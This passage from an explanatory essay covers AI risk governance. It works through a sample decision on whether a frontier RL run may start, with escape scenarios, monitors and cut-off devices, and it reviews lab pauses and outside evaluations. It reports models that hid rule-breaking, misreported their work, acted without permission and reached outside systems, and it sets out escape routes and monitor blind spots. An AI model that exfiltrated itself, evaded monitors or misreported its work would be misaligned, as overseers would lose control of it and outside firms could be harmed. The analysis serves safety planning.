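20,000 / (20,000 + 6,720) ≈ 75%

as the chance that none of them gets out. To raise that chance enough to meet the cut-off of 1 in 100,000, the red team would need about 672 million hours without a success, or a thousand times the length of the run. The figure of 75% would also apply only until the model became better at escaping than the red team.

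## Using the bounded list to decide whether to train or deploy

A red team's failure to escape gives the developer in the example some confidence, but somebody still has to decide whether the run starts on day 1. Besides the list of scenarios and limits, that decision requires a tolerance (the highest probability at which the developer will accept a harm of a given size), a rule for scenarios that nobody can put a limit on, and a person with the authority to say no.

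The tolerance is separate from the cut-off of 1 in 100,000 that the developer used for screening, which only settled which scenarios deserved more work. It should also come first, because a developer that has already seen the results can choose a tolerance that the run happens to meet. Suppose the developer settles on this:

| Harm to outsiders | Highest accepted probability per run |
|---|---|
| Up to $1 billion, with nobody killed or badly hurt | 1 in 1,000 |
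| More than $1 billion, or any death or serious injury | 1 in 100,000 |

If the industry did 1,000 runs that each just met the stricter limit, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 1%. At the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues suggested for a deployment, that chance would be about 63%.

Developers can't show by arithmetic that 1% is acceptable, especially to people who never agreed to the risk. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects companies to train only if they can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses. Mowshowitz would accept some interference if the damage was well within the company's ability to pay and the company did pay, but not if it was unbounded. Heelan's standard is simple, but no developer can show that the probability of interference is zero, as a literal guarantee would require. Mowshowitz's standard suggests setting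 the dollar figure no higher than the developer could pay, but it doesn't help set a limit for deaths.

### Comparing the run with the tolerance

Based on the earlier figures, staff leave the scoring service's connection open in 1 run in 100, and agents then almost certainly misuse it. The route through the sandbox wall adds a chance of about 1 in 900 per run. If the monitor detects an attempt and staff stop the run within 60 minutes, the damage stays below $260 million. But there is a 1 in 10 chance that the monitor has a blind spot that hides every attempt, and then the damage could pass $1 billion in under four hours.

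| | Tolerance | Run as designed | After three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach outside systems | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 50,000 |
| They do so and the monitor never notices | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 500,000 |

The run as designed fails on both lines, so the developer has to change or cancel it. Staff copy the packages in by hand and lock the connection closed, with a 1% chance that the lock doesn't work as they believe. They also give the sandboxes and the perimeter separate configuration files, so that one wrong line in a file can't open both. They then add a device that disconnects the whole cluster if anything contacts an address outside an approved list. The last column assumes that the device fails 1 time in 10, independently of everything else.

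Without the device, the bottom right figure would be 1 in 50,000 and the run would fail again. Because the decision depends on this one device, staff should test it before day 1. The test should include address lookups, which an OpenAI model used to reach a chatbot in September.

The figures also leave out scenarios nobody has thought of. If 60% of the developer's past surprises matched nothing on its list, the listed routes might account for only 40% of the risk. The estimate would then rise from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 200,000, which is still within the tolerance.

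### Scenarios without a limit

Nobody can put an upper bound on the harm from stolen weights, or a probability on the next model learning from this run's transcripts to hide its rule-breaking. An analyst who leaves these entries blank is in effect treating them as zero. But a developer that refused to train until every entry was filled would never train, since nobody can put a defensible probability on extinction either.

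A workable rule is to apply the refusal only to scenarios that survived screening. If one of these has no limit, the developer has to remove something it requires before the run can start. For example, the weights have to leave through the network. If staff lower the traffic cap to 1 megabit per second, even a copy a quarter of the original size would take 46 days to send, and the run lasts only 14. Agents would have to shrink the file to about a thirteenth of its original size to get a copy out in time. For the inherited trick, staff can lock the transcripts away until someone has checked them.

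### Absolute and marginal risk

The comparison so far uses absolute risk, the total chance that the run causes a given harm. A developer could instead report marginal risk, which is how much the run adds to the danger that would exist without it. OpenAI's main safety policy uses a version of this idea. Under the 2025 revision, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it poses is "net new" and meets other criteria.

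Marginal risk makes sense for misuse because a criminal needs only one capable model, so a second model of equal ability may add little risk. But the risks of escape add up across runs. If nine rivals each do a run with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model attacks an outside firm, the chance of at least one attack is about 0.90%. A tenth run raises it to about 1.00%, so its marginal risk is almost the same as its absolute risk. A developer therefore can't excuse its own run by pointing to the other nine.

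A better argument for marginal risk is that a careful developer's pause might let a careless one take the lead. That could be true, but the developer would need to know how careless its rivals are, and OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic aims to be candid about absolute risk in its risk reports, even when a model adds little to the danger from others. That is the better practice because readers can then judge for themselves how much the comparison should reassure them.

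### Numbers and words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but sets no numerical limit on its probability. The $5 billion accident in the first example run would be five times California's threshold for catastrophe but far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address lesser harms.

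Hardly any test result could clearly breach a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Nobody will mistake that phrase for a measurement, whereas a number can be very misleading, as General Electric's odds of 1 in 400 trillion for a failed reactor shutdown show. Still, a number is better where there are records, as there are for connections left open. Elsewhere the developer can use a condition that staff can check, such as "the scoring service has no route to the internet". An engineer who finds on day 6 that this is false can halt the run without first settling what "sufficiently" means.

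### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines under which developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Sam Altman had given the reason two weeks earlier, when he said that the industry's older frameworks concentrated on deploying finished models and that OpenAI now wrote safety cases before RL runs likely to improve a model significantly (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

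The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes how people and AI agents would search the training tasks for any that reward cheating, and adjust the scoring programs to penalise it. Developers would track whether the model recognises tests, and decide how much recognition would block progress. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide things there. For containment, saved versions of the model in training would attack the sandboxes and every service the model could touch, including the scoring service in the example. Transcripts would go into storage that nobody can edit.

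*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, reports that a training run pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time. If the pause worked, it would have prevented the run from continuing unattended when the engineer left an alert until morning.

The operating practices come closest to a decision procedure. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in its argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team must reply to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, a prepared plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

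After a serious incident, researchers repeat parts of the training with something changed to find what caused the behaviour. The company then publishes its findings, and it tells affected outsiders as soon as possible. OpenAI had reason to include prompt notification in its principles, because it took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that OpenAI's agents had breached a statistics portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. The example developer needs the same ability to keep misaligned behaviour from passing to its next model.

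The guidelines cover only RL training, so they don't apply to an agent that works for OpenAI's staff using their passwords. However, OpenAI said in November that a model needs a safety review before each new stage.

It is also unclear whether a safety case has to include a worst credible scenario. Mowshowitz's outline includes "worst-case stress tests", but lists them under measuring alignment, which suggests they test how badly the model behaves under pressure. They would be little help in estimating how much damage 2,000 badly behaved agents could do before somebody stopped them. Another heading, "residual risk completeness", might cover that, but Mowshowitz worries that it relies on listing dangers one by one. Neither he nor 卜 mentions a required limit on harm or a numerical tolerance. A team could therefore follow the published advice closely and still leave each executive to decide privately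 how much risk is too much.

### Who can say no

Giving each leader a veto is better than taking a vote, because one worried leader can stop the run. But the leaders are all senior managers of the company that wants the model, and the author of the dissent report has no veto. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to board members and technical staff.

In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The September guidelines give bodies like this committee access to the safety cases for training runs, but not the power to stop the runs.

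Committee member Paul Christiano, in lectures he gave on his own behalf, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Spread evenly over 1,000 training runs, that comes to about 1 in 1,400 per run, or 70 times the example's stricter tolerance. The risk would not really be spread evenly, and Christiano hopes that companies will be more careful than this scenario assumes. Still, if OpenAI published a tolerance, outsiders could ask how the committee reconciles it with an estimate like his.

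### What has stopped runs and releases so far

OpenAI has paused work on its most capable models several times. Right after the Hugging Face attack in July, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. In August, it announced a two-week pause in RL training of models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It cited the attack and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, so a written threshold was part of the reason. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be at that level, OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

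After a model in training reached the outside chatbot on 20 September and the automatic stop failed, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. Tom's Hardware reports that a spokesperson told Axios training would resume "only when we are confident" that additional safeguards were in place. The guidelines for safety cases came out after that, but Altman had said on 14 September that OpenAI wrote such cases, so one may have existed for this run. If so, it did not account for either the gap in the network or the broken stop. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming frontier training.

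GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a decision based on tests. OpenAI dropped its planned release in late September because the model was more often dishonest about what it had done than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said this was separate from the training pause. Altman described it as part of the normal course of business. But a company that only compared each model with the previous one could let safety decline a little with every release, as long as no single decline was large enough to notice.

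Incidents also led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, even though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the old rating. If several break-ins didn't change the conclusion of those arguments, the arguments probably left out whatever worried Anthropic. Anthropic has no strict definition of either rating, so outsiders can't tell whether the change should have stopped any training or deployment.

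Incidents seem to have driven most of these decisions, but decisions that follow incidents are also more likely to become public. If a safety case persuades a company not to start a run, no victim can disclose the decision and nobody has much reason to announce it.

### Outside reviewers

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most about the alignment tests, because the model might behave better when it recognises a test and because METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught.

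METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody deciding whether to train a model, or to release it for the first time, has that evidence. It is also fairly weak. If nothing else is known, the formula for predicting the future from a clean record gives only about an 8% chance that four weeks without a major incident will be followed by another 48. METR did have other evidence, but it was relying on the weeks without an incident because it doubted some of that other evidence.

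METR was harsher about the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, judging that it did not adequately support its conclusion. These reviews show that a reviewer with enough access can recognise when a conclusion is probably right but the argument fails to establish it. They also show that the reviewer's role is limited, because Opus 4.6 was already public when METR criticised Anthropic's argument, and METR had no power to withdraw it.

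OpenAI has since given reviewers earlier access. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, initially to assess models during training and internal use. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that, under Apollo's agreement, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months with access to saved versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight, whether models have tried to do so, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.

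OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The condition on employees' information matters most for loss of control, because the engineer who left a connection open may be the only person who knows about it. Four months is far longer than the example run, so reviewers like these could check the company's methods but not every run.

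### Thresholds that all developers share

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is part of its case for common rules. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring they need before passing each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

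Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* combined this with the limits Altman and Brockman want, which are based partly on perplexity. The limits could change over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. To pass the first, developers would have to show that they can still monitor their models, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

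The post gives no number for any threshold and doesn't say what a developer would have to show to pass. OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will take some judgment. In a statement quoted by Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Starting with monitoring is sensible because so many limits on harm assume that somebody notices the problem. For the example run, a usable version might require the monitor to catch 99 of 100 staged escapes by the current model, with no two misses on the same route. A capability threshold would tell the developer when it has to make its case, but the developer would also need a tolerance to know whether the case was good enough.

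According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could supply those details. US agencies have already issued voluntary practices for training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, under these practices, a developer should start or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. That is another verbal threshold, but the practices also include a pass-or-fail check. Before restarting agents after an incident, staff should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work.

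### The example run on one page

The developer can put the whole decision on one page. The on-call engineer may halt the run without asking anyone. Restarting it requires the agreement of every reviewer who approved the run. One of those reviewers should lose nothing if the run is late.

| | Attack on outside firms | Stolen weights | Inherited trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Agents get out through the scoring service or the sandbox wall and break into other firms | Agents copy the model to outside computers and keep it running there | The next model learns from this run's transcripts to hide rule-breaking |
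| Barriers | Locked connection; separate configuration files; cut-off device; monitor; halt | All of those, plus a traffic cap of 1 megabit per second and encrypted weights | Lock on the transcripts; a named person who checks them |
| Harm limit | $260 million if staff stop the run within 60 minutes; otherwise none | None once a copy is out | None once the next model is in use |
| Probability limit | 1 in 50,000; 1 in 500,000 that the monitor never notices | At most 1 in 50,000, since a copy can't leave without an outside connection | None |
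| Assumptions | The device works 9 times in 10 and shares no settings with the lock; each victim loses at most $20 million | Agents can't change the cap or shrink the file to a thirteenth of its size | Nobody copies the transcripts elsewhere; the check finds tricks that the monitor missed |
| Trigger for revision | Any change to the network; a practice halt that takes over 60 minutes; an escape test that the model used to fail | Agents reach the weights file or the network equipment; somebody asks for a higher cap | Somebody asks to train on the transcripts; staff find cheating that the monitor missed |
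| Before day 1 | Test the device, including address lookups | Lower the cap and confirm that it holds | Lock the storage and name the person |
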